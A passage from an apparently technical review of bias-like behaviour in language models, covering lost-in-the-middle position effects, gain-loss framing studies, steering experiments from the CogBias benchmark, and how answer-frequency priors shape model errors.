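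| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.56, 0.24, 0.20 |

By the fourth layer the U shape is gone, and the weights fall steadily from the first token to the last. Residual connections slow the collapse but do not prevent it. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved more generally that influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of λ over all layers is infinite, as it is for any constant λ above zero. If the sum is finite, because attention contributes less and less in deeper layers, the collapse never completes.

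The theorem applies to networks with infinitely many layers, so it can't directly predict whether a given model will show a U. But it identifies λ as the quantity to measure. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated λ at each layer of five pretrained models and found that it fell with depth in most of them. The size of λ strongly affects how much influence stays on the last token. In a 24-layer network with λ fixed at 1/2, about 6 parts in 100 million would stay there throughout.

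### No guarantee of a U shape

Herasimchyk and colleagues claim in their abstract to prove that transformers with causal masks produce a U-shaped bias. Their propositions for networks of finite depth show only that, under a regularity condition on the average attention weights, adding layers moves influence towards earlier tokens and strengthening the residual connections moves it towards later ones. These opposing effects can produce a U, but they can also produce a slope in either direction, as in the table at four layers and at one. The U shape comes from computing the product with values of λ measured in real models.

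Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, treat a transformer's depth as continuous and conclude that neither the causal mask nor the residual connections alone guarantee a U-shaped position effect. They give sufficient conditions for the middle of the input to have less influence than both ends, but a network need not satisfy them.

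They also describe the role of residual connections more cautiously, saying that these can preserve an existing preference for late positions back to the input but need not create one. Herasimchyk and colleagues build in such a preference by measuring influence on the last token's output. This is reasonable, since the model predicts from that output, but it means that a network that left its input unchanged would show perfect recency.

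The recency effect that the simplest theory predicts is also very narrow. With residual connections, Chowdhury's formula has a spike at the final token. Over the other tokens, influence falls smoothly from the beginning of the prompt to the end, so the second-to-last token has less influence than one in the middle. A spike on one token can't explain why Veseli and colleagues' models favoured whole passages near the end of the prompt. Something else must spread the advantage over nearby tokens, and positional encoding is an obvious candidate.

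### Positional encoding and layer normalisation

Some models use a decay mask, which lowers each attention score by an amount m for every token of distance. Within a layer, a token's weight then falls exponentially with distance. Across layers the effect is less simple. According to Wu and colleagues, the influence of a token x positions back is, up to constant factors,

C(t + x, x) × exp(−m × x)

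where t grows with the number of layers. The binomial coefficient C(t + x, x) counts the routes that cover the distance x, and it grows with distance while the exponential shrinks. The product peaks at

x = t / (exp(m) − 1)

For m = 0.01 and t = 32, the peak is about 3,200 tokens back. In a shorter prompt, the earliest tokens benefit most. In a much longer one, the peak lies inside the prompt and the beginning loses its advantage, which resembles the fading primacy that Veseli and colleagues found. But the theory has no term for the length of the context window, so the change would occur at a fixed number of tokens, whereas they found it at about half of each model's window. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the U shape from mostly short training texts, which would make it an effect of the data. An influence curve that peaks in the middle of a long prompt is also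 the opposite of a U, so the decay mask needs residual connections to produce a U.

Most current models use rotary encoding instead. It rotates the vectors that determine attention scores by an angle proportional to each token's position, so each score depends on the distance between two tokens. Wu and colleagues analysed the case where a model uses only the slowest rotation, about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Attention weights then fall off roughly as exp(−c × (distance/10,000)²), where c is a constant. If c is 1, a token 1,000 positions back loses 1 percent of its weight. Rotary encoding should therefore favour recent tokens much less than a decay mask does.

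An intervention on trained models shows that positional encoding contributes to recency. When a prompt contains worked examples, models often favour the answers given in the last few. In Llama and GPT-J, which both use rotary encoding, *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) traced this to the part of the attention score that depends on position. Reducing that part in selected heads lowered the standard deviation of accuracy across different example orders, averaged over five datasets, from 0.31 to 0.24 in Llama and from 0.38 to 0.34 in GPT-J. Much of the sensitivity to order remained, so either the intervention was incomplete or order matters for other reasons too.

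The theories cover layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before the attention step, in less detail. Chowdhury leaves it out because, in an untrained network, it rescales every position by about the same amount. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't model it separately either, but their measured λ already includes any effect it has on the strength of attention. Layer normalisation might help explain why λ falls with depth. If the residual stream grows as layers add to it, but normalisation keeps the input to attention at a constant size, the attention output becomes a smaller share of the total. Layer normalisation would then indirectly favour recent tokens. None of these papers includes an experiment that removes layer normalisation to test this.

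### Predicted and measured profiles

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their predictions on five pretrained models from 2022 and 2023, all of which use a decay mask. They measured an input token's influence by the gradient, which is how much the probability of the predicted next token changes when that input token's vector changes slightly. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts of 2,048 tokens from each of three text collections.

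One prediction used only the mask, the positional encoding and the measured λ. Another added a coarse estimate of how content affects attention, which raises or lowers each token's weight on itself and is the same for all other tokens. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured influence across positions. Each cell shows the lowest and highest values over the three collections.

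| Model | Attention only | With residual connections | With residual connections and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | -0.83 to -0.52 | 0.60 to 0.62 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| MPT-7B | -0.56 to -0.35 | 0.79 to 0.93 | 0.47 to 0.68 |
| MPT-30B | -0.68 to -0.47 | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.63 to 0.83 |
| BLOOM-7B | -0.58 to -0.35 | 0.77 to 0.93 | 0.41 to 0.66 |
| BLOOM-176B | -0.57 to -0.49 | 0.86 to 0.98 | 0.80 to 0.96 |

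Chowdhury credits Herasimchyk and colleagues with correlations of 0.88 to 0.98, but their full results range from 0.63 to 0.98, even if we take the better of the two residual predictions each time. Adding content improved the correlation in Falcon-RW-7B and MPT-30B and worsened it in the other three models.

The predictions with residual connections are still far better than the attention-only ones, which ranked positions in roughly reverse order. Herasimchyk and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far influence would have to move on average, as a fraction of the prompt, to turn one profile into the other. It was 0.58 to 0.69 for attention alone and 0.01 to 0.21 with residual connections.

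The attention-only prediction is a weak baseline, however. It puts nearly all the influence on the first token, so its distance from the measured profile is roughly the average position of the measured influence, which in these models is a little past the middle of the prompt. A flat profile, with its average at 0.5, might come within 0.1 or 0.2 of the measured one. Comparing the theory with a flat line and with a curve that rises towards the end would show how much the predicted U shape improves the fit.

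The test also covers only decay masks. The researchers couldn't derive equally sharp predictions for rotary encoding, which all the models tested by Veseli and colleagues use.

### Untrained and trained networks

Researchers have now looked for position effects both in untrained networks and in networks whose training data gave position no importance.

Chowdhury separated the effect of architecture from that of training by measuring gradients in a 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with random weights, on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The predictions of Herasimchyk and colleagues don't separate the two, because they use a λ measured in trained models. An untrained network hasn't learned to weight some earlier tokens more than others, so its attention is close to uniform and the simple formulas apply. The gradient profile was an uneven U whose rank correlation with the formula was 0.99. Removing rotary encoding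 made almost no difference, as expected, because rotating random vectors doesn't change how they are distributed. Untrained GPT-2 models had a similar profile.

After pretraining, Qwen2-0.5B still had a U-shaped profile, which Chowdhury interprets as an architectural baseline that standard training does not overcome. But training also changed the profile considerably. The ratio of highest to lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000, the spike on the last token spread over the final 10 to 15 percent of the prompt, and new spikes appeared at the boundaries between documents. Training might therefore have produced a similar profile from a different starting point. Testing this would require changing the initial profile and then training the network.

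Wu and colleagues ran the other test with small attention-only networks. Each input contained eight labelled items and a query, and the network had to output the label of the item that matched the query. When the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere, the trained networks still favoured early positions, more strongly with more layers, and showed no U-shaped pattern. A decay mask weakened the preference for early positions more than rotary encoding did.

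The U-shaped pattern in retrieval accuracy appeared only when the matching item was always first or last in the training data, and only with positional encoding. With a causal mask but no positional encoding, the network learned to prefer the first position but not the last. These results support an architectural origin for primacy but suggest that the U-shape also depends on the data. Researchers have studied the role of data more directly by training models from scratch on memory tasks.

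### Influence is not use

The theory describes how much a token could affect the output, while Liu and colleagues measured how often models answer correctly, and the two can differ. A model might find a fact in the middle of a prompt through a head that attends to whatever matches the question. Averaging attention over 1,000 unrelated prompts hides such a head because it attends to a different place each time. A large gradient also doesn't mean that the model uses the token well. Changing a punctuation mark might alter the next-token probabilities without helping the model answer anything.

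Chowdhury acknowledges this gap, as do Herasimchyk and colleagues. Chowdhury says the gradient doesn't directly measure retrieval accuracy, although the paper's conclusion calls the lost-in-the-middle effect structurally inevitable. So far, the gradients and the accuracy results come from different sets of models.

Influence and accuracy would be fairly easy to measure in one model. Researchers could take the prompts that Veseli and colleagues used, compute the influence of the relevant passage at each position and check whether it predicts accuracy there. They could then scale the attention outputs up or down, which changes λ. If the theory explains the lost-in-the-middle effect, strengthening attention should move both influence and accuracy towards the beginning. Very strong scaling would damage the model whether or not the theory is correct, so the result would count only if accuracy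 on short prompts stayed the same.

### Preferences for an answer slot

Models also favour certain places in a list of options. *Anchored Answers* traced this preference inside GPT-2, and the newer models in *CogBias* often chose differently depending on the order of presentation too. Veseli and colleagues cite earlier work in which models choosing from a list of candidate answers consistently showed primacy, which grew with input length for some models.

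This looks like another case of primacy, but the theory of influence can't explain it. Influence has no sign, so if the first option affects the output more than the others, it could make the model more likely to choose that option or more likely to reject it. The distances are also small, since a list of four options may take up fewer than 100 tokens.

The options usually also carry labels, and a model might prefer the letter A wherever it appears. That preference would be an output prior, unrelated to how attention moves information. A simple test is to label the options in reverse, so that the first is D and the last is A, while shuffling which answer goes where. If the model then favors the last option, it prefers the letter, and if it still favors the first, it prefers the position. Presenting the options without a question would help separate a standing preference from one that depends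 on how the model reads the question, because only the standing preference should remain.

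## Framing effects, and steering many biases at once

The theory of position effects can't explain framing effects, because "saved" and "lost" can stand at exactly the same place in a prompt.

### Saving 200 people or letting 400 die

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 choices on four problems modelled on the disease problem. Each put 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, equipment in a storm or hectares of forest in a fire. The safe option kept a third of them for certain, and the gamble kept either all or none. Each problem had a gain wording ("200 people are saved for certain") and a loss wording ("400 people will die for certain").

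Seven cards gave details such as cost, timing and reliability. Before choosing, a model could open a limited number of them, with the limit set at zero, two, three or four. The gap in the table is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

| Model | Safe, gain wording, no cards (%) | Safe, loss wording, no cards (%) | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
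|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models chose the safe option less often when the options were worded as losses, as people do. The gap among Tversky and Kahneman's respondents was 50 percentage points.

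The cards seem to have reduced the effect in most models, but most of the details they added counted against the gamble, so they could have pushed a model towards the safe option without making it less sensitive to wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this explanation. In a regression, loss wording lowered the log odds of a safe choice by 2.1 both with no cards and with four, even though the gap between wordings fell from 27 to 7 percentage points. As with belief bias under chain of thought, a constant shift may change fewer answers when the model already strongly favours one option. Subtracting 2.1 cuts safe choices from 88 to 48 percent if the log odds start at 2, but only from 99 to 95 percent if they start at 5.

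GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 don't fit this pattern. As the limit rose from two cards to four, safe choices under loss wording fell from 60 to 34 percent in GPT-4o-mini and from 97 to 90 percent in Qwen3, although the cards mostly favoured the safe option. The comparison between no cards and two cards is also less well controlled than the later ones, because models with no cards answered at once, while models with cards first had to choose which to read.

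In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73 percent of those runs and GPT-4o in 66 percent, while both chose it at least 96.7 percent of the time in every other scenario. The models may have learned the textbook answer to the disease problem, or the mention of deaths may matter in itself. The two descriptions of the outbreak may also not be equivalent, since "200 people are saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400. If a reader takes it to mean that at least 200 will live, preferring it to 400 certain deaths isn't an error.

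The gap without cards also depended on the exact wording. Across the original text and two paraphrases, it varied by 7 points in the most consistent model and 50 points in the least consistent.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students. Students who opened no cards or one card chose the safe option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording. Those who opened more cards showed no clear difference between the two wordings. But the students decided how many cards to open, they always saw the gain scenarios first, and each topic had only one wording. The gap could reflect the topics or fatigue, so the results don't establish that information protects people from framing.

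### When the situation changes too

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario offered 0.5 points for certain, a 50 percent chance of 1 point or a 25 percent chance of 2 points, so all three options had the same expected value. Payne scored the choices 0, 1 and 2 from safest to riskiest, then subtracted the average score under gain wording from the average under loss wording.

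The size and direction of the effect depended on the story. It was between +1.40 and +1.84, out of a possible 2, for a coach in a championship game, and between +0.23 and +0.64 for two military crises. A company merger produced little effect in either direction. For a professional considering a career change, every model took less risk under loss wording (-0.37 to -0.60).

Payne concludes that models acquire human heuristics with human language, and that the language of each scenario determines which ones they apply. The results are consistent with this, but the two versions of a scenario often describe different situations. The championship game is tied in the gain version, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A losing team usually has good reason to gamble, so this isn't a framing effect in the strict sense, which requires the two descriptions to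 be equivalent. GPT-4o explained its gamble as the only realistic chance of a comeback, but none of the options could produce one, because they only limited how many more points the opponent would score. The model seems to have applied a rule that makes sense in most sports writing to a problem where it didn't help.

This difference might also explain conflicting results on reasoning models. According to Chandramouli and Gernand, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to framing but reasoning models were not. Payne found no such divide, and measured an effect of +1.64 in the championship game for o3, a reasoning model. A reasoning model could ignore a change of wording and still respond to being 15 points behind.

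### Leaving only the arithmetic

Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same gambles in mathematical notation, replacing the gain or loss wording with a starting point at or below zero. When the models could call the options equally good, o3 did so in all 200 of its answers and GPT-4o in 196. When Payne made them pick one, both chose the certain option in every valid answer, whatever the starting point.

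Payne takes this as evidence that the bias depends entirely on the language of the problem. But the mathematical prompt also stated that the value of an outcome equals its size and asked for the action with the highest expected value. Those instructions describe a decision-maker who doesn't care about risk or the starting point, so a model's answer under them may not match the choice it would make without them. The experiment therefore shows that both models can calculate the gambles' expected values correctly, but not that words cause the bias. The forced choices are also ambiguous because the certain option always came first. In one answer, o3 explained that it broke the tie in favour of the risk-free option, but a preference for the first position would have led to the same choice.

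A better comparison would keep the notation but leave out the value rule and the objective. Another would keep the stories but make one option clearly better. When the expected values are equal, calculation gives no reason to prefer any option, so even a weak association with the wording can decide the choice. If loss wording adds a roughly constant amount to the log odds of the gamble, its effect on the probability of choosing the gamble should shrink as the difference in expected value grows.

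### A task with a right answer

Auctions avoid the problem of ties. In the experiments in *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), three bidders each had a private value for an item, between 0 and 49 dollars. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly one's value, regardless of the other bids or one's attitude to risk. This strategy can never lose money, so loss aversion gives no reason to bid less.

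GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B nevertheless bid too little, by between 0.5 and 5.3 dollars on average. Human bidders in such auctions tend to bid too much. The models' written plans suggest a reason. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit, which is sensible when the winner pays their own bid but pointless here.

Giving the models a risk-averse persona raised their average error from 3.20 to 4.71 dollars, but the change was not significant in a stricter test that treated the four models as the units of analysis. A risk-seeking persona raised the share of plans with aggressive language from 6 to 66 percent but had no detectable effect on the size of the errors. A prompt based on endowment, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it, seemed to make bids worse, but the effect was not significant after correction for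 multiple tests.

So descriptions of risk can change a decision in which risk should play no part. This suggests that the bids reflect associations with the words rather than a stable attitude to losses. But the plans are weak evidence about the underlying computation, since some prompts changed the bids without changing the plans as expected, and others changed the plans as expected without changing the bids.

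The evidence on framing is much thinner than the evidence on anchoring or belief bias. These three studies record what models choose and write. They identify nothing inside the model comparable to the edges that carry an anchor's influence or the vectors for validity and plausibility, so they can't establish whether "lost" changes how the network values the options or only which answer it favours at the end. Patching activations between the gain and loss versions of one scenario would be an obvious first step.

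### Four families of bias in one benchmark

*CogBias* includes framing in its study of activations, but only as one of 30 biases in one of its four families. Each family uses a single existing dataset.

| Family | What might bias the model | How the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | A hint in a management scenario, such as a rival's recent success | One of 11 percentages from 0 to 100 |
| Information processing | The order of two AI systems' responses | The name of the better system |
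| Social | Stereotypes, when a story doesn't give enough information | One of three lettered options |
| Response | The order of the options in an opinion question | A lettered option |

The Judgment items come from Malberg and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B showed some bias in every family. In the Response family, for example, the models picked the first option about 78 percent of the time, versus 37 percent expected by chance. Adding a warning to the prompt greatly reduced this preference but made Judgment answers slightly worse overall. Framing was an exception within Judgment. The share of framing answers that matched the control rose from 17.7 to 24.3 percent, though most still differed.

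### What the probes detected

The researchers trained probes on the last-token residual stream of Llama and Qwen. They first compared prompts that contained a biasing element with prompts that also contained an instruction to avoid bias. The probes were more than 99 percent accurate even at the first layer, and at layer 40 they were perfect for all 30 Judgment biases, including framing. The researchers realised that the probes had learned to detect the instruction.

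The second design in *CogBias* put a paragraph of guidance in both prompts. In the Judgment family, one paragraph described past examples as often reliable and the other described them as unreliable. Probe accuracy averaged 97.8 percent across the four families. *CogBias* presents this as evidence that the network represents the biases themselves, but the paragraphs still differ in wording and have opposite meanings, so a probe that only detected which one the model had read would score just as well.

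The labels also depend on the guidance in the prompt, not on whether the model's answer was biased. A model's activations could encode the guidance perfectly even if the model ignored it. A probe would provide better evidence if it could predict, among prompts with identical guidance, which answers the biasing element would change.

### Steering with the learned vector and with random ones

The researchers took the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of guidance as their steering vector and subtracted it at every token with a strength α. They tried 31 strengths from 0 to 3, at layers 5, 10 and 15 of Llama and layers 0, 5 and 10 of Qwen, with 100 test items per family. If they spread the Judgment items evenly, only about three concerned framing. The bias score is the share of answers that count as biased under each family's rule. The table gives the average reduction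 across the two models and the best setting in each.

| Family | Reduction in bias score (%) | Llama: layer and α | Qwen: layer and α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 27.9 | 15, 2.6 | 0, 3.0 |
| Information processing | 28.4 | 10, 3.0 | 0, 3.0 |
| Social | 29.7 | 15, 1.7 | 10, 0.4 |
| Response | 26.0 | 15, 1.6 | 10, 0.3 |

*CogBias* summarises its result as a 26 to 32 percent reduction in bias with a negligible loss of ability in Llama, but these two findings come from different settings. Llama lost less than one point on average across 25 general benchmarks at α = 0.1, where the bias score fell by only 5 to 9 percent. Qwen lost 19 points on average, and 50.5 points on a test of medical knowledge, when steered against Judgment biases. It lost about one point or less when steered against Social and Response biases.

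The control experiments are more damaging. At α = 1.5, the researchers compared each learned vector with 100 random ones of the same size. Averaged over the two models and four families, the learned vectors lowered the bias score by 0.120 and the random ones by 0.113. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and in three cases the random vectors did better. Vectors from one family also worked almost as well on the other families, changing the score by an average of -0.13, compared with -0.14 on their own family.

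Any sufficiently strong disturbance seems to lower the score, possibly because a disrupted model gives fewer answers that count as biased, without judging any better. In an early trial, accuracy on ten trivial questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 100 to 6.7 percent at α = 0.5. The researchers argue that the learned vectors still have a small, systematic advantage, but their table doesn't show one in every case.

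The same problem affects the comparison between models in *CogBias*. The vectors for Llama and Qwen are almost perpendicular, but we would expect this of any two separately trained networks, because they have no common set of axes. The bias score falls at similar rates in both models as α increases (a correlation of 0.62), and *CogBias* suggests that the two share a functional organisation. But if random vectors also lower the score, we would expect similar curves even without any shared representation of bias.

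### Two mechanisms or two prompt formats?

The researchers divide the bias families into two groups. Judgment and Information processing biases need strong steering in early layers, while Social and Response biases need only weak steering in middle layers. The researchers compare the first group to the errors that dual-process theory attributes to fast, automatic thinking, and the second to shallower habits that come from training a model to be an assistant.

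Only Qwen shows the split in layers. In Llama, layer 15 was best for Judgment, Social and Response, and the groups differ only in steering strength. The "middle" layers, 10 and 15 of 80, are in the first fifth of the network. They were also the deepest layers in the main search, and α = 3.0 was the greatest strength tested. All four of Qwen's best settings use a layer at the edge of the range searched, so a wider search might have found different ones. An earlier, coarser search covered layers up to 70, and in each model it found the same best layer for all four families.

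Since each family has its own dataset, the design can't separate the effect of bias type from the effect of prompt format. Social and Response questions offer a few short lettered options, Judgment questions offer 11 percentages, and Information processing questions ask the model to compare two whole responses. A disturbance of a given size could easily change a choice between letters but not a choice among percentages. Each family also has its own rule for what counts as a biased answer.

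The grouping is odd even on the researchers' own terms. The tests for Information processing and Response both measure a preference for whatever comes first, so they should probably fall on the same side of the split if it reflected two mechanisms. They fall on opposite sides, which fits an explanation based on format better.

Testing each bias in both answer formats would help show whether the best steering settings depend on the bias or the format. Researchers could write an anchoring question and an opinion question in two versions each, one with 11 percentages and one with three lettered options, and find the best layer and strength for each combination. If the best settings depended on the bias and not the format, that would support two mechanisms. Researchers would also need to count unusable answers separately and subtract the effect of random vectors, because otherwise they might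 only be measuring how easily any disturbance disrupts answers in each format.

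## Answer frequency as a rival explanation

A model's output prior is its tendency to favour an answer whatever the question. This tendency partly determines how easily a disturbance or a misleading number changes the model's answer. Even if it only reflects how common the answer is in the training text, it could look like a heuristic.

Bayes' rule shows how a common answer can beat a correct one:

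P(right | prompt) / P(wrong | prompt) = [P(prompt | right) / P(prompt | wrong)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)]

The first factor on the right-hand side is the evidence, and the second is the prior. Suppose the evidence favours the right answer 10 to 1, but the prior favours a wrong answer 20 to 1. The product is 10 × 1/20 = 1/2, so the wrong answer wins 2 to 1. In logits, the evidence gives the right answer a lead of 2.3 and the prior subtracts 3.0. If the evidence were 1,000 to 1, the right answer would win 50 to 1. Errors should therefore occur mostly where the evidence is weak and should favour common answers.

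Relying on a prior helps a model predict text, because the common continuation is usually right. It makes less sense for counting letters, which has exactly one right answer. But a network that counts imprecisely has only limited evidence for that answer, and a strong prior can still outweigh it.

### Embers of autoregression

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that training a model to predict each token from the ones before it (autoregression) should leave traces in how it performs other tasks. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, and their paper is the source of the GPT-4 results on ciphers and counting that Ku and colleagues describe. GPT-4's accuracy on the cipher was 51 percent when the answer was probable and 13 percent when it was improbable. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 percent.

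One of the errors shows the influence of the prior. The cipher moved each letter 12 places along the alphabet, and the hidden message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first letter, the position of the comma and the lengths of the first four words are correct, but the rest is just a fluent sentence. With a shift of 13, which McCoy and colleagues found to be over 100 times more common in internet text, GPT-4 decoded the same message correctly.

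Improbable word strings might be harder for a model to process, whether it reads or writes them. McCoy and colleagues checked this by varying the probability of the input. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21 percent of probable sentences with the 13-letter shift and 11 percent of improbable ones. Across their tasks, the probability of the input mattered less than that of the output, as the answer-frequency explanation predicts.

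GPT-4 is an old model, and it answered without the long reasoning that newer models write. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. It also used more reasoning tokens on improbable answers in all four tasks where the paper varied the probability of the answer.

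o1-preview was much better than GPT-4, but the probability of the answer mattered at least as much as it did for GPT-4. The odds of a correct answer were about 7 times higher for probable sentences than for improbable ones in GPT-4, and about 13 times higher in o1-preview. We would expect this if reasoning strengthens the evidence but leaves the prior in place, much like the constant shift that could explain why chain of thought reduces belief bias. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could affect either the text of the reasoning or the choice between several lines of reasoning. They could not tell which, because the reasoning is hidden from users. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on later reasoning models, and if a model got nearly everything right, there would be little to measure except the number of tokens.

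### From digit frequencies to neurons

Probable sentences are also grammatical and meaningful, so the cipher results don't isolate frequency. Digits are a cleaner case. In many natural collections of numbers, the leading digit follows Benford's law:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 1 is the first digit of about 30 percent of numbers and 9 is the first digit of less than 5 percent. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in the text used to pretrain OLMo 2, an open model. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems in which every digit was equally common in the correct answers. The models overproduced small digits. In Mistral-7B, 1 often made up more than 12 percent of the digits.

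Shao and colleagues also looked at the first wrong digit in each incorrect answer. Those digits were skewed even more strongly towards small values, as Bayes' rule predicts if errors happen where the evidence is weak.

They traced the preference to MLP neurons in the last layers. They scored how strongly each neuron favours each digit and added up the scores for each digit. The totals had a correlation of 0.949 with the digits' frequencies in the training text, though over only ten digits. While the model was writing digits, they switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most favoured the digit 1. The share of 1s fell in all 16 combinations of model and task. In Mistral-7B it fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percent on the task of finding roots to the nearest integer.

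Switching off the neurons barely changed accuracy, which moved by between -1.4 and +1.3 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, it corrected 5.1 percent of the answers to linear equations, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, so it must also have spoiled about 4.4 percent. The neurons clearly affect how often the model writes 1. The evidence that they cause its mistakes is weaker, because any small disturbance might correct some answers and spoil others. Switching off random neurons would be the obvious comparison. Shao and colleagues don't claim that digit frequencies in the training text caused the bias, since showing that would require changing the training.

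### Common words, common answers

One result appears to be evidence against the frequency hypothesis. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) had eight models count each letter in 10,000 words. The best, GPT-4o, made a mistake on 17 percent of the words. Errors were almost uncorrelated with how common a word was (rank correlations between -0.05 and 0.02). They increased with the number of repeated letters, measured as the number of letters minus the number of distinct letters (correlations between 0.45 and 0.72). Fu and colleagues attribute the errors to the difficulty of counting.

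Fu and colleagues measured the frequency of the word in the question, but the hypothesis is mainly about the frequency of the answer. The answer here is a list of counts, and most letters in a word occur once. A model with a strong prior for 1 would therefore go wrong on just those words that contain repeated letters, which is the pattern they found. The same pattern would appear if repeated letters were harder to count. The direction of the errors could distinguish the two explanations, because an output prior should make the models count too few repeated letters, while difficulty alone should also produce some counts that are too high.

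### Random numbers and round numbers

If a question gives no reason to prefer any answer, the model's probabilities should show its prior directly. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, used the request "Give me a random integer between 1 and [N], inclusive" and calculated the exact probability of each number by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that spell it and the probability that the model then stops. Without the stopping probability, the probability of 1 would include the probability of 17.

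The distance from a uniform choice is

distance = ½ × sum over n of |P(n) − 1/N|

It is 0 if all numbers are equally likely, and at most 0.967 when N is 30. The table shows five of the 15 model pairs for that range.

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, instruction-tuned | Favourite number, base | Favourite number, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
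| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

All 15 pairs became less uniform after instruction tuning. Gemma 3 4B went from having no preference for 17 to choosing it with probability 0.9996.

Frequency in text does not easily explain these numbers. Round numbers are common in writing, but base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as a uniform choice would (0.92 to 1.12 times as often, excluding the ends of the range). Tuned models almost never chose them, at 0.06 times the uniform rate for numbers up to 30 and close to zero for numbers up to 100. However, the base models' prompts included two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9, which may have led them to spread their choices.

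*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini both favoured 47, 57, 42 and 73, and likewise concludes that such choices don't simply reflect how often numbers occur in the training data. It also describes a survey in which people avoided multiples of 10 when choosing at random, because those numbers don't look random. So the tuned models avoid round numbers much as people do, although Ansari found no counterpart in the older psychology he consulted. The models may have learned which numbers look random to people.

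When a question calls for round numbers, the preference reverses. *One Size Fits None* (2026) asked models for investment advice, and 89 to 100 percent of the percentages they recommended were multiples of 5. Choosing whole numbers uniformly would give 20 percent. Web search reduced the share to 63–69 percent for the GPT-5.4 models, but only from 100 to 96 percent for GPT-4o. Rounding is normal in financial advice, so the preference for multiples of 5 is not necessarily an error.

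The output prior therefore depends on the kind of answer the prompt asks for. This makes the frequency hypothesis more plausible but also harder to test. If we let the prior vary with every detail of the prompt, it can explain any result, so for the hypothesis to be useful, researchers have to measure the prior separately from the bias.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a method for separating a model's stable prior from the evidence in each prompt, and tests it with a shift cipher. The prompts contain random strings of letters, and the possible answers are the 26 shifts that could have produced them. Random strings hide no message, so no shift is more plausible than another, and any consistent preference must come from the model. The frequency hypothesis predicts that models will favour a shift of 13.

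### A fixed prior cannot create anchoring

For a question about a number, we can split the logit of each answer into three parts:

logit(answer) = prior + evidence from the question + push from the anchor

The matched control has the same question and the same prior as the anchored prompt, so subtracting its logits from the anchored prompt's leaves only the anchor's effect. A prior that doesn't depend on the anchor therefore can't produce anchoring, however strong it is. The same is true when comparing a high anchor with a low one.

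In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) placed an irrelevant function, ending in a line such as "assert False", above programming problems. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, repeated that line in 81 percent of its answers on average across five such lines. Without the irrelevant function, the lines appeared in 4.5 percent of its answers. The normal frequency of these lines accounts for the 4.5 percent but not for the rest. It also didn't predict which lines Codex would copy most often. Codex normally wrote "return False" in 11.5 percent of its answers and "assert False" in none, but it copied "return False" 65.6 percent of the time and "assert False" 92.7 percent.

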